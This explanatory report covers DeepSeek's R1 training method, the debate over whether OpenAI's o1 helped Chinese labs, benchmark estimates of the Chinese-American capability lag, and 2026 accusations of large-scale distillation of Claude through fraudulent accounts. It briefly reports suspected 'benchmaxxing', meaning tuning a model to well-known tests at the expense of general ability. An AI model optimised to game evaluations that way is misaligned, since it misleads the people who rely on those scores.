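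### How GRPO works

The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares a model's attempts at a question with one another. For each question the model writes a group of attempts, and each receives a reward r. GRPO then computes an advantage A for each attempt:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model tries a problem four times and only the first attempt is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.43 = −0.58. Training makes the first attempt more likely and the others less likely.

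Large changes can wreck a model, so GRPO limits them. Let ρ be the probability that the updated model gives to an attempt, divided by the probability that the model gave it when it wrote the attempt. Training tries to maximise the average over the group of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × drift

The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, the correct attempt contributes at most 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08, so there is no further gain from making it more than 20% more likely in one round. DeepSeek found that a large ε worked better, so its actual limit was looser. The last term subtracts a small penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced from time to time.

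GRPO simplifies Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017. PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward. GRPO saves that memory and computation by using the group's average reward instead. When DeepSeek compared the two on a small model, PPO did considerably worse at its usual settings but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. A lab without GRPO could therefore probably have reached a similar result with OpenAI's older algorithm, but with more memory, computation and tuning.

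Both algorithms depend on the model being right some of the time. If every attempt in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who refereed DeepSeek's paper for *Nature*, makes this point in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* and concludes that DeepSeek needed a base model that could already guess fairly well. In one experiment, DeepSeek used groups of 16 attempts. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, about 15% of such groups contain at least one correct attempt (1 − 0.99¹⁶), which is enough for it to start learning. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 tries, only 0.16% do.

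DeepSeek's early failures fit this account. Its first attempts, with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models' answers became repetitive as they grew longer. DeepSeek saw gains when it moved to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero reasoned well, but it switched between English and Chinese within an answer, and its reasoning was hard to follow. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model in four stages. It first trained the model on a few thousand worked examples, the "cold start", to teach it a readable style. It then ran RL on reasoning problems. Next, it used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions, added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other tasks, and retrained the base model on the whole set. Finally, it ran RL on all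 kinds of tasks.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 (%) | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL alone | 77.9 | 1,444 | 24.7 |
| R1 after stage 1 | Cold-start examples | 59.0 | 1,534 | 50.1 |
| R1 after stage 2 | RL on reasoning problems | 74.0 | 1,687 | 55.8 |
| R1 after stage 3 | Retraining on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 1,746 | 62.1 |
| R1 | RL on all tasks | 79.8 | 2,029 | 87.6 |

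AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to everyday requests over those of a reference model. The finished R1 was far better than R1-Zero at such requests and at programming, but only about two points better on AIME, a mathematics competition. If DeepSeek had obtained its cold-start examples from OpenAI, they would explain R1's style of answering much better than its mathematical ability.

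### The cost of R1 and the question of OpenAI's data

In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, whose supplement gives the training cost for the first time. Assuming the same chip rental price as for V3, DeepSeek spent $202,000 on R1-Zero, $10,000 on creating fine-tuning data and $82,000 on R1. The total of $294,000 is about a twentieth of the $5.6 million for V3, the model on which R1 was built. Both figures leave out salaries and earlier experiments. The R1-Zero run took 198 hours on 512 chips, and R1 took about 80 hours more.

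The referees also asked about OpenAI. In January 2025 the press had reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on their models' outputs, and American officials have since made similar accusations. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. The *Nature* version adds that DeepSeek trained the base model only on web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. According to the paper, DeepSeek did not add these answers on purpose.

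One of the referees, Lewis Tunstall of the AI platform Hugging Face, could not be completely sure that R1 had not learned from OpenAI examples, but thought other labs' replications showed that R1's training recipe was probably good enough without such examples. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication".

The denial covers only the reasoning examples and the base model's data. For the 200,000 other examples, DeepSeek reused part of V3's fine-tuning data, and it does not describe where that data came from. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave DeepSeek 0 for disclosing how it acquires data, although the raters had access to its statement about web pages and e-books.

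DeepSeek also changed its account of the cold-start examples. In the January preprint, Guo and colleagues listed several sources they had explored, including "directly prompting models" for detailed answers, without naming the models. The *Nature* supplement describes a more specific process, in which R1-Zero wrote the solutions, a program discarded the wrong ones, and DeepSeek-V3 and human annotators tidied up the rest. The two accounts are compatible, and the second, if complete, removes most of the suspicion about where the examples came from.

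### What o1 contributed

OpenAI's o1 could have helped the Chinese labs by supplying data or by showing that such a model could be built. It could also have helped them very little, if they were already working toward one.

The case that Chinese labs trained on o1's outputs is weakest for R1. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, so nobody could collect it in bulk through an ordinary account. The text that DeepSeek gathered for its base model ends in July 2024, two months before o1 came out, so the OpenAI answers on those web pages must have come from earlier models. DeepSeek also tested reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024. Reinforcement learning alone raised its score on AIME 2024 to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had fine-tuned in the normal way. Reasoning can therefore emerge without o1's outputs,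 though R1 scored much higher, at 79.8%. Other researchers did manage to train models on o1's answers, so the evidence about R1 does not rule out that Alibaba or Moonshot did the same.

There is much better evidence that the methods behind reasoning models like o1 were already public. DeepSeek published the training method GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1, with its mathematics model DeepSeekMath. Google researchers showed in 2022 that language models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps. In the same year, a group from Stanford and Google introduced STaR, in which a model trains on its own reasoning chains that led to correct answers. On the day o1 was released, van Doorn (2024) opened a discussion among users of the proof checker Lean, *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"*. Jason Rute replied within minutes that OpenAI's approach was "very reminiscent"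 of what worked in formal theorem proving.

None of this earlier work used the R1 recipe, however. DeepSeekMath learned from worked solutions before its RL stage, and the RL raised its score on a standard mathematics benchmark by only about five points. The *Nature* version groups that project with studies that also rewarded the quality of intermediate steps, an idea that OpenAI researchers had helped to popularise in 2023. While developing R1, DeepSeek tried rewarding individual steps but found them too hard to define and judge. It also tried a tree search inspired by DeepMind's Go programs, which failed because a text has far more possible continuations than a Go board has moves. DeepSeek would have had little reason to try either approach if OpenAI's announcement had revealed the method, but it gives no dates and may have tried them before the announcement.

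OpenAI's announcement of o1 showed that the goal was reachable. If a lab has five possible approaches, only one of which works, and can test only one at a time, it will need three tests on average to find the right one. If a rival's success rules out all but two, it will need one and a half. Knowing that something can be done also changes how a lab interprets its own failures. After DeepSeek's models of 7 and 16 billion parameters learned nothing useful, a team that had seen o1's scores had good reason to suspect that the models were too small and to try a larger one, instead of drawing the natural conclusion that the idea was wrong. The main runs cost only a few hundred thousand dollars, so doubt about the idea was probably a bigger obstacle than money, at least for a lab that already had a strong base model.

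DeepSeek treated o1 as the target. Guo and colleagues credit OpenAI as the first to improve results by lengthening the chain of thought, and note that no earlier public method had matched o1's general reasoning.

The release dates weakly support this reading. Three Chinese labs released reasoning models within twelve days in November, and two released stronger ones on the same day in January. Labs that had arrived at the idea separately would probably have released their models further apart. But competition also bunches releases, since a company with a half-finished model will hurry out a preview when a rival publishes one, and two of the November models had "preview" in their names.

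Release dates do not show when the work began. R1-Zero's main run took about eight days and R1's took three or four, so a lab with a base model and working RL software could have started on 12 September and still released a model in November, or it could equally have started in the spring. DeepSeek's account of its test on Qwen2-Math-7B leaves its own start date unclear. DeepSeek writes that it conducted these experiments "prior to the launch" of o1, but the phrase may refer to the small model's release in August, since the stated purpose was to use a model that could not have seen reasoning data. If the experiments themselves came before the launch, DeepSeek was already applying large-scale RL to base models when OpenAI announced o1, and the announcement did little more than encourage it.

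OpenAI's starting date is also uncertain. Lambert traced o1 to a project called Q*, which the press had reported in November 2023. If Q* already contained the main idea, Chinese labs failed to find it in the ten months before o1's release, then needed only about four months once OpenAI had shown that it worked. This is the best argument that the disclosure itself mattered. The best counterargument is that DeepSeek could not have produced R1 much before January 2025, because RL had failed on its smaller base models and its larger ones date from May and December 2024. Both arguments are probably partly right. DeepSeek had the algorithm, a large enough model and researchers working on RL for mathematics before September 2024, so without o1, a model like R1 would more likely have been delayed by months than by years.

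Several American labs also followed OpenAI. Google released its first reasoning model in December 2024, a month after the first Chinese ones. Anthropic followed with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, a month after R1, so the Chinese labs did not learn how to train a reasoning model from Anthropic.

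## How far behind Chinese models are, and what the gap can show

DeepSeek needed about four months to match OpenAI's o1 in mathematics. Across a wider range of tasks, most evaluators put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of tests. For Kimi K3, Moonshot's July 2026 model, estimates range from six weeks to half a year.

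Almost all published estimates of the lag are backward-looking. An evaluator takes a Chinese model, finds when an American model first did equally well, and counts the months between the two. A forward-looking lag is the time until a Chinese lab matches today's best American model. It has to be forecast, and it is longer when American labs have just made a large advance.

### Epoch AI's capabilities index

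Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. Epoch AI fits a statistical model to all the results at once to estimate how capable each AI model is, how hard each benchmark is, and how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. Two models tested on different benchmarks can then be compared if enough other models were tested on both. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

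By this measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Between July and December 2025, Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek released four models that scored between 144.6 and 145.3, while the American record rose from 150 in August to 154 in November, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro.

The measurement error is large compared with the lag. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version of K2, the confidence interval runs from 142.8 to 147.0. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since OpenAI released o1-preview, so that interval spans about three and a half months of progress.

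Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, have been an average of four months, or 8 points, behind since January 2026. An earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months. The measured lag can be this much shorter because American progress comes in jumps. A single release can open a gap of several points at once, even if an American model first passed the Chinese one only a few months earlier.

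### How CAISI turns test results into months

In November 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, ran its own evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking. It judged the model the most capable Chinese model so far, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. K2 Thinking scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on a mathematics contest (93.1% against 91.8%) and slightly lower on hard science questions (83.8% against 86.9%). It was much weaker than GPT-5 on tasks that required acting over many steps. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, K2 Thinking solved 40.0% and GPT-5 solved 73.5%.

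CAISI (2026) then tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains and concluded that it was about eight months behind. The table shows some of the scores, in percent, with the overall estimate in the last row.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics contest) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
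| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| PortBench (translating programs between languages) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| Overall capability estimate | 800 | 999 | 1,260 |

CAISI also uses item response theory, in a simple version. Each model has a capability C and each task a difficulty D, and the model's chance of solving the task is

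p = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − C)/400))

If C equals D, the chance is one half. Every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by ten. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, so its odds on any given task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). Where V4 Pro succeeds half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time. Where V4 Pro succeeds 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should reach 99%, a difference that is easy to miss. Two models can therefore look nearly equal on an easy benchmark and far apart on a hard one.

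CAISI converts points to months by drawing one trend line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones, then measuring the months between them. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. If GPT-5 also scores near 800, American labs gained about 460 points in those eight months, or nearly 60 a month. At that rate, the statistical uncertainty in V4 Pro's score, 28 points either way, equals only about two weeks of progress.

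The choice of tasks matters much more. In DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro looks about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which came out only two months before it. One objection to CAISI's figure is that outsiders cannot check it, because PortBench is CAISI's private test and the puzzles come from a set that the ARC Prize Foundation does not publish. CAISI answers that it committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a faulty installation unlikely. Keeping the questions secret also prevents labs from training on them. V4 Pro did badly on the hacking challenges too, which CAISI took from a platform run by Arizona State University, so the private tests alone don't account for the gap.

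CAISI's equal weighting of domains is harder to defend. One hacking benchmark counts as much as three mathematics contests together, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only part of the tasks. Giving less weight to hacking and puzzles would reduce the estimated lag to less than eight months, while counting only difficult unseen tasks would increase it.

### Hacking skills

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute measured the lag on cyber tasks alone. It gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged in difficulty from the level of a data analyst with little security knowledge to that of an expert with ten years' experience. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did as well as the best American models from four months earlier. DeepSeek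 V4 Pro matched a model five months older.

UK AISI also has models attack simulated computer networks from start to finish. One network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on it as an American model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did not get as far as an American model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it was new. UK AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. Its earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data and put the general gap at four to eight months.

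The institute considers the network results weaker evidence than the short-task results, because it has fewer networks. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underrates them slightly. A more serious limit is that the lag measures only how long open models took to match past American models. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the American models of February 2026, but in April Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest advances in hacking the institute had ever seen. It was unclear whether open models would repeat those advances on the same schedule.

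Kimi K3 gave a first indication of the gap in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two tests. One of them, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks. In each, a model gets a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and tries to turn it into a working attack.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
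|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks that ended in full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. The 76% figure comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which suggests distillation might explain why K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks.

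UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited them to some of their usual tests, so K3's overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench and has a wide margin of error. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, which normally block many hacking requests. The results therefore compare the models' underlying abilities, and an ordinary customer would notice a smaller difference. Even so, K3 never gained full control in 41 tasks, which puts it clearly behind models that did so about half the time.

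### Kimi K3 and the rankings of late 2026

K3 did so well on general tasks that some observers declared the race even. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that Chinese models lagged American ones by six to eight months. In Moonshot's own comparison, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released a week earlier, on 19 of 35 benchmarks.

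*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), estimated K3's lag on two indexes. On the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, K3 ranked third and was about six weeks behind. Its provisional ECI score of 155.5 put it roughly five months behind. Trend lines through several models gave longer lags, about three months on the Intelligence Index and six on the ECI. The analyst also estimated Mythos Preview's ECI score at 161 and projected that Chinese models would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced the model.

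scaling01 trusts the ECI more, because Artificial Analysis chose its weights by hand and, at the time, gave 58% of them to agent tasks and short coding problems. Labs can practise these intensively with reinforcement learning. Moonshot's list of 35 benchmarks likewise contained no hacking tests and little serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and so hardly a neutral judge, also suspected tuning. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, wrote that K3's brittleness smelled of "benchmaxxing", the practice of optimising a model for well-known tests at the expense of its general ability.

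Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October, giving 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or answers. The result supports the suspicion, as the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points in the previous version to 12 in the new one (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The private tests don't explain all of the increase, because the company also added difficult scientific tasks and dropped some old tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro is furthest behind on the scientific tasks and on HLE-Diamond, a set of expert-level questions, where it scores 37% against 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it leads all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, with 67%.

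| Model | Developer | Intelligence Index v5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 46 |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | 43 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | 32 |

These scores date from late October 2026, except Qwen4-Max's, which appeared in mid-November. TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports its score. On the same day, Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported Alibaba's announcement that the model had beaten both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on coding benchmarks. Qwen4-Max could beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding and still trail it on the index, because coding is only a quarter of the index.

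Ordinary users see a smaller difference. On the website Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in the third week of November, with a rating of 1,527, and Kimi K3 as the highest-rated Chinese model, with 1,488. Under the usual formula for such ratings, which has the same form as CAISI's, a 39-point lead means that voters prefer Gemini's answer about 56% of the time. Most people ask questions that both models can answer, so their votes are weak evidence of how the models compare on the hardest tasks.

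Newspapers often report the gap as a percentage, which is the least informative measure because it depends on how hard the test is and can't be converted into time without a rate of progress. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6% for June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, gives about 3% for October. In the same month, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 21% below the leader on the Artificial Analysis index.

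### Less computing power as an explanation

One would expect a steady lag if Chinese labs were following American ones. After an American lab releases a model, a Chinese lab would notice what is new, work out how to do it, then train and test its own version. If these steps take about as long each time, the lag stays about the same. Epoch AI points out that even a lab that learned all of a rival's methods on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run.

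But labs that learned nothing from their rivals could also stay a fixed distance behind if they had less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. Single training runs differ by a similar ratio. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 4.2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train K2 Thinking, and speculatively estimates that OpenAI used about 16 times as many, 6.6 × 10²⁵, to train GPT-5.

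If American and Chinese labs increase their computing power at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant, and so does the lag. Let R be the ratio and g the factor by which effective computing power grows each year. Effective computing power means the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use them. The poorer lab then reaches any given level later by

log R / log g years

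Suppose, for illustration, that labs use four times as many operations each year and that better methods make each operation six times as productive. Effective compute then grows by a factor of g = 24 a year. With a tenfold disadvantage, the lag is log 10 / log 24, or 0.72 years (just under nine months). That is close to CAISI's eight months, and the calculation doesn't assume that Chinese labs wait for American releases to copy.

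The calculation assumes, however, that the poorer lab's methods are always as good as the richer lab's. A lab that had to discover everything itself with a tenth of the computing power would run fewer experiments and probably find each improvement later. If each came only three months late, the lag would grow from just under nine months to more than ten. The measured lags are mostly shorter than that. Either Chinese labs invent as quickly as American ones despite having fewer chips, or some of the methods reach them from outside. The papers on model design contain evidence of both. The calculation is rough because it depends on growth rates that nobody outside the labs knows exactly.

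Computing power also explains only part of the difference in models' scores. K2 Thinking used about a fifth of the operations that Epoch AI estimates for the original GPT-4 of 2023, but scored 19 points higher on the ECI. Elon Musk's xAI may have used a hundred times as many operations for Grok 4 as Alibaba did for a Qwen3 model released in the same month, but Grok 4 scored only two points higher. Better methods and data clearly account for much of the improvement, and methods can spread between countries more easily than chips. Epoch AI nevertheless thinks computing power matters most over time. It tentatively attributes the steady lag to a steady gap in total computing power, and doubts that the lag will shrink much in the next two or three years.

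### Export controls and K3's chips

The United States restricts what Nvidia can sell to Chinese companies, and the rules have changed repeatedly. In December 2025 the White House defended a plan to let Chinese customers buy H200 chips that had passed a security inspection, while keeping the newer Blackwell generation in the United States (Yang, 2025, *White House Defends Plans to Send Nvidia AI Chips to China*). The H200 is more powerful than the H800s that DeepSeek used for V3.

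American officials say that Chinese labs have obtained Blackwell chips despite the US ban. In February 2026 an unnamed senior official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on them, probably in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government knew, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, made a similar accusation about Moonshot's K3. He wrote that Moonshot had bought servers with GB300 chips, which are Blackwells, and had used others in Thailand, probably to train its models. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* notes that Kratsios published no evidence. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. Schwartz reported in The Information that the Commerce Department was formally investigating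 whether Chinese companies were gaining access to advanced American chips.

If Kratsios is right, K3 shows what a Chinese lab can do when it is less short of chips. The increase from K2's one trillion parameters to K3's 2.8 trillion would be partly due to better hardware, and the lag in the summer of 2026 would be shorter than export controls were meant to enforce. If Kratsios is wrong, Moonshot narrowed the gap with weaker chips, and a shortage of computing power is a less convincing explanation for the lag in general. By late November the outlook for Chinese models had worsened. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

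### Observations that would separate the explanations

A lab that follows American releases and a lab that works alone with fewer chips could both be eight months behind for years, so the length of the lag isn't enough to tell them apart. The two labs would behave differently when conditions changed.

One such change occurs when an American lab builds a model and holds it back. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but when Anthropic announced it on 7 April, only a limited group of users could use it. This should have made it harder for a Chinese lab that depended on studying American models to match Mythos Preview quickly, but would not have affected a lab working independently. The test is imperfect because in June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, which scores almost as high on the ECI. A longer interval between completion and release would be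 more informative. If Chinese progress slowed some months after American labs stopped releasing their best models, and the supply of chips had not changed, dependence on American releases would be the better explanation.

The reverse experiment is a sudden change in the supply of chips. If a Chinese lab received several times more computing power and its lag fell quickly, a shortage of computing power had been holding it back. A lab that only follows American releases would train faster but still have to wait for each release, so its lag should settle at a few months and never reach zero. The chip sales of 2026 might have provided such an experiment, but labs do not publish how much computing power they have, and American labs changed their release policies in the same year.

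Chinese models come closest to American ones on public coding and mathematics tests and fall furthest behind on unseen tasks, hacking and long scientific work. This pattern is consistent with Chinese labs aiming at targets that American labs have made visible. But long, difficult tasks may also need more reinforcement learning, and so more chips, in which case an independent lab with few chips would show the same weakness. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator could compare tasks that need equally heavy training but differ in whether American labs have published results on them.

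The clearest sign of independence would be a Chinese lab regularly achieving new capabilities first. A lab with a tenth of the computing power would seldom lead overall, but it should sometimes be first to a new kind of capability when the necessary experiments are cheap. Reasoning models were such a capability, since the main runs for DeepSeek's R1 cost less than $300,000, but OpenAI still built one first. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but every lab was already trying to win on that test, so its lead is weaker evidence of independence than a new capability that American labs then had to copy.

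## Accusations that Chinese labs trained on American model outputs

Chinese labs could also keep pace by training on the outputs of American models. Most such accusations concern Claude. DeepSeek's papers don't credit Anthropic for DeepSeek's model designs, and Anthropic released its first reasoning model a month after R1. Published methods and release dates therefore give little evidence that Chinese labs learned from Anthropic. But if they trained on Claude's outputs on the scale that Anthropic alleges, they are not an independent baseline for judging Anthropic.

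Distillation is an ordinary technique that Geoffrey Hinton and others described in 2015, and developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models. The dispute is about permission. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using outputs to train competing models, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. The companies and the US government allege that Chinese labs got access anyway by hiding who they were. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) points out that no clear legal precedent settles whether distilling a competitor's model infringes its intellectual property.

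The accusations cover several uses of American models. A lab can collect an American model's answers and train its own model to imitate them in SFT. It can also use the American model to grade attempts by the lab's model during RL, or to write tasks for the lab's model to practise on. In each case, Anthropic counts a request and its answer as one exchange.

### The accusations of 2026

Since January 2025, OpenAI had suspected DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs. On 12 February 2026, it sent a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Reuters reported that OpenAI used the memo to accuse DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the capabilities of American labs. OpenAI said it had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees, and that employees had written code to collect American models' outputs automatically. According to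 Lawfare, Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries on Gemini the same month.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about four-fifths of the exchanges to MiniMax and less than 1% to DeepSeek, the subject of OpenAI's memo.

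| Date in 2026 | Accuser | Accused | Alleged volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | Anthropic | MiniMax | over 13 million exchanges |
| 23 February | Anthropic | Moonshot | over 3.4 million exchanges |
| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek | over 150,000 exchanges |
| 10 June | Anthropic | Alibaba | over 28.8 million exchanges |
| 8 September | NSA, CISA and FBI | six companies | billions of tokens in millions of exchanges |
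| 10 September | Anthropic | seven labs | nearly 200 million exchanges, 151 million of them Alibaba's |

According to Anthropic, MiniMax sought skills in agentic coding (programming tasks that a model carries out over many steps) and the use of software tools. Moonshot sought these too, along with data analysis and image understanding. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. It also had Claude write harmless replacements for politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these to train its own models to steer away from censored topics.

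The White House took up the issue on 23 April in a memorandum by Michael Kratsios. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes Kratsios as writing that foreign campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to extract capabilities from American models. That figure resembles Anthropic's February count, so the memorandum may not be independent evidence. Kratsios conceded that the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported his view that the copies only appear to match the originals, at a fraction of the cost.

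The memorandum came shortly before President Trump's trip to Beijing, where Axios expected him to seek economic concessions. The day before the memorandum, a House committee had advanced a bill called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Kratsios promised to share information with the companies and explore ways to hold the foreign labs accountable. Lawfare doubted that this would frighten Chinese labs.

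The June accusation concerned Alibaba. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes a letter from Anthropic, dated 10 June, about the largest known extraction attack on the company. In it, Anthropic alleges that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account, no more than a busy customer might send. Anthropic therefore could not have recognised the campaign from any one account's volume and had to find what the accounts had in common.

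The US government's most detailed statement is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory that the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation issued on 8 September 2026. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

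Two days later, Anthropic published a longer report of its own. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) puts the total in that report at nearly 200 million exchanges across five campaigns. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic named seven labs, including the phone maker Xiaomi, and attributed 151 million exchanges to an Alibaba campaign aimed at the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. It is unclear whether the 151 million include June's 28.8 million, so adding the two figures could count some exchanges twice.

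### What the access logs can prove

Only the American companies hold the logs. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, agrees with the accusers on most points but describes the counts as allegations by the providers that nobody has independently verified. Drawing a conclusion about Chinese models from the logs requires showing that the accounts belonged to a particular lab and that the lab trained on what the accounts collected.

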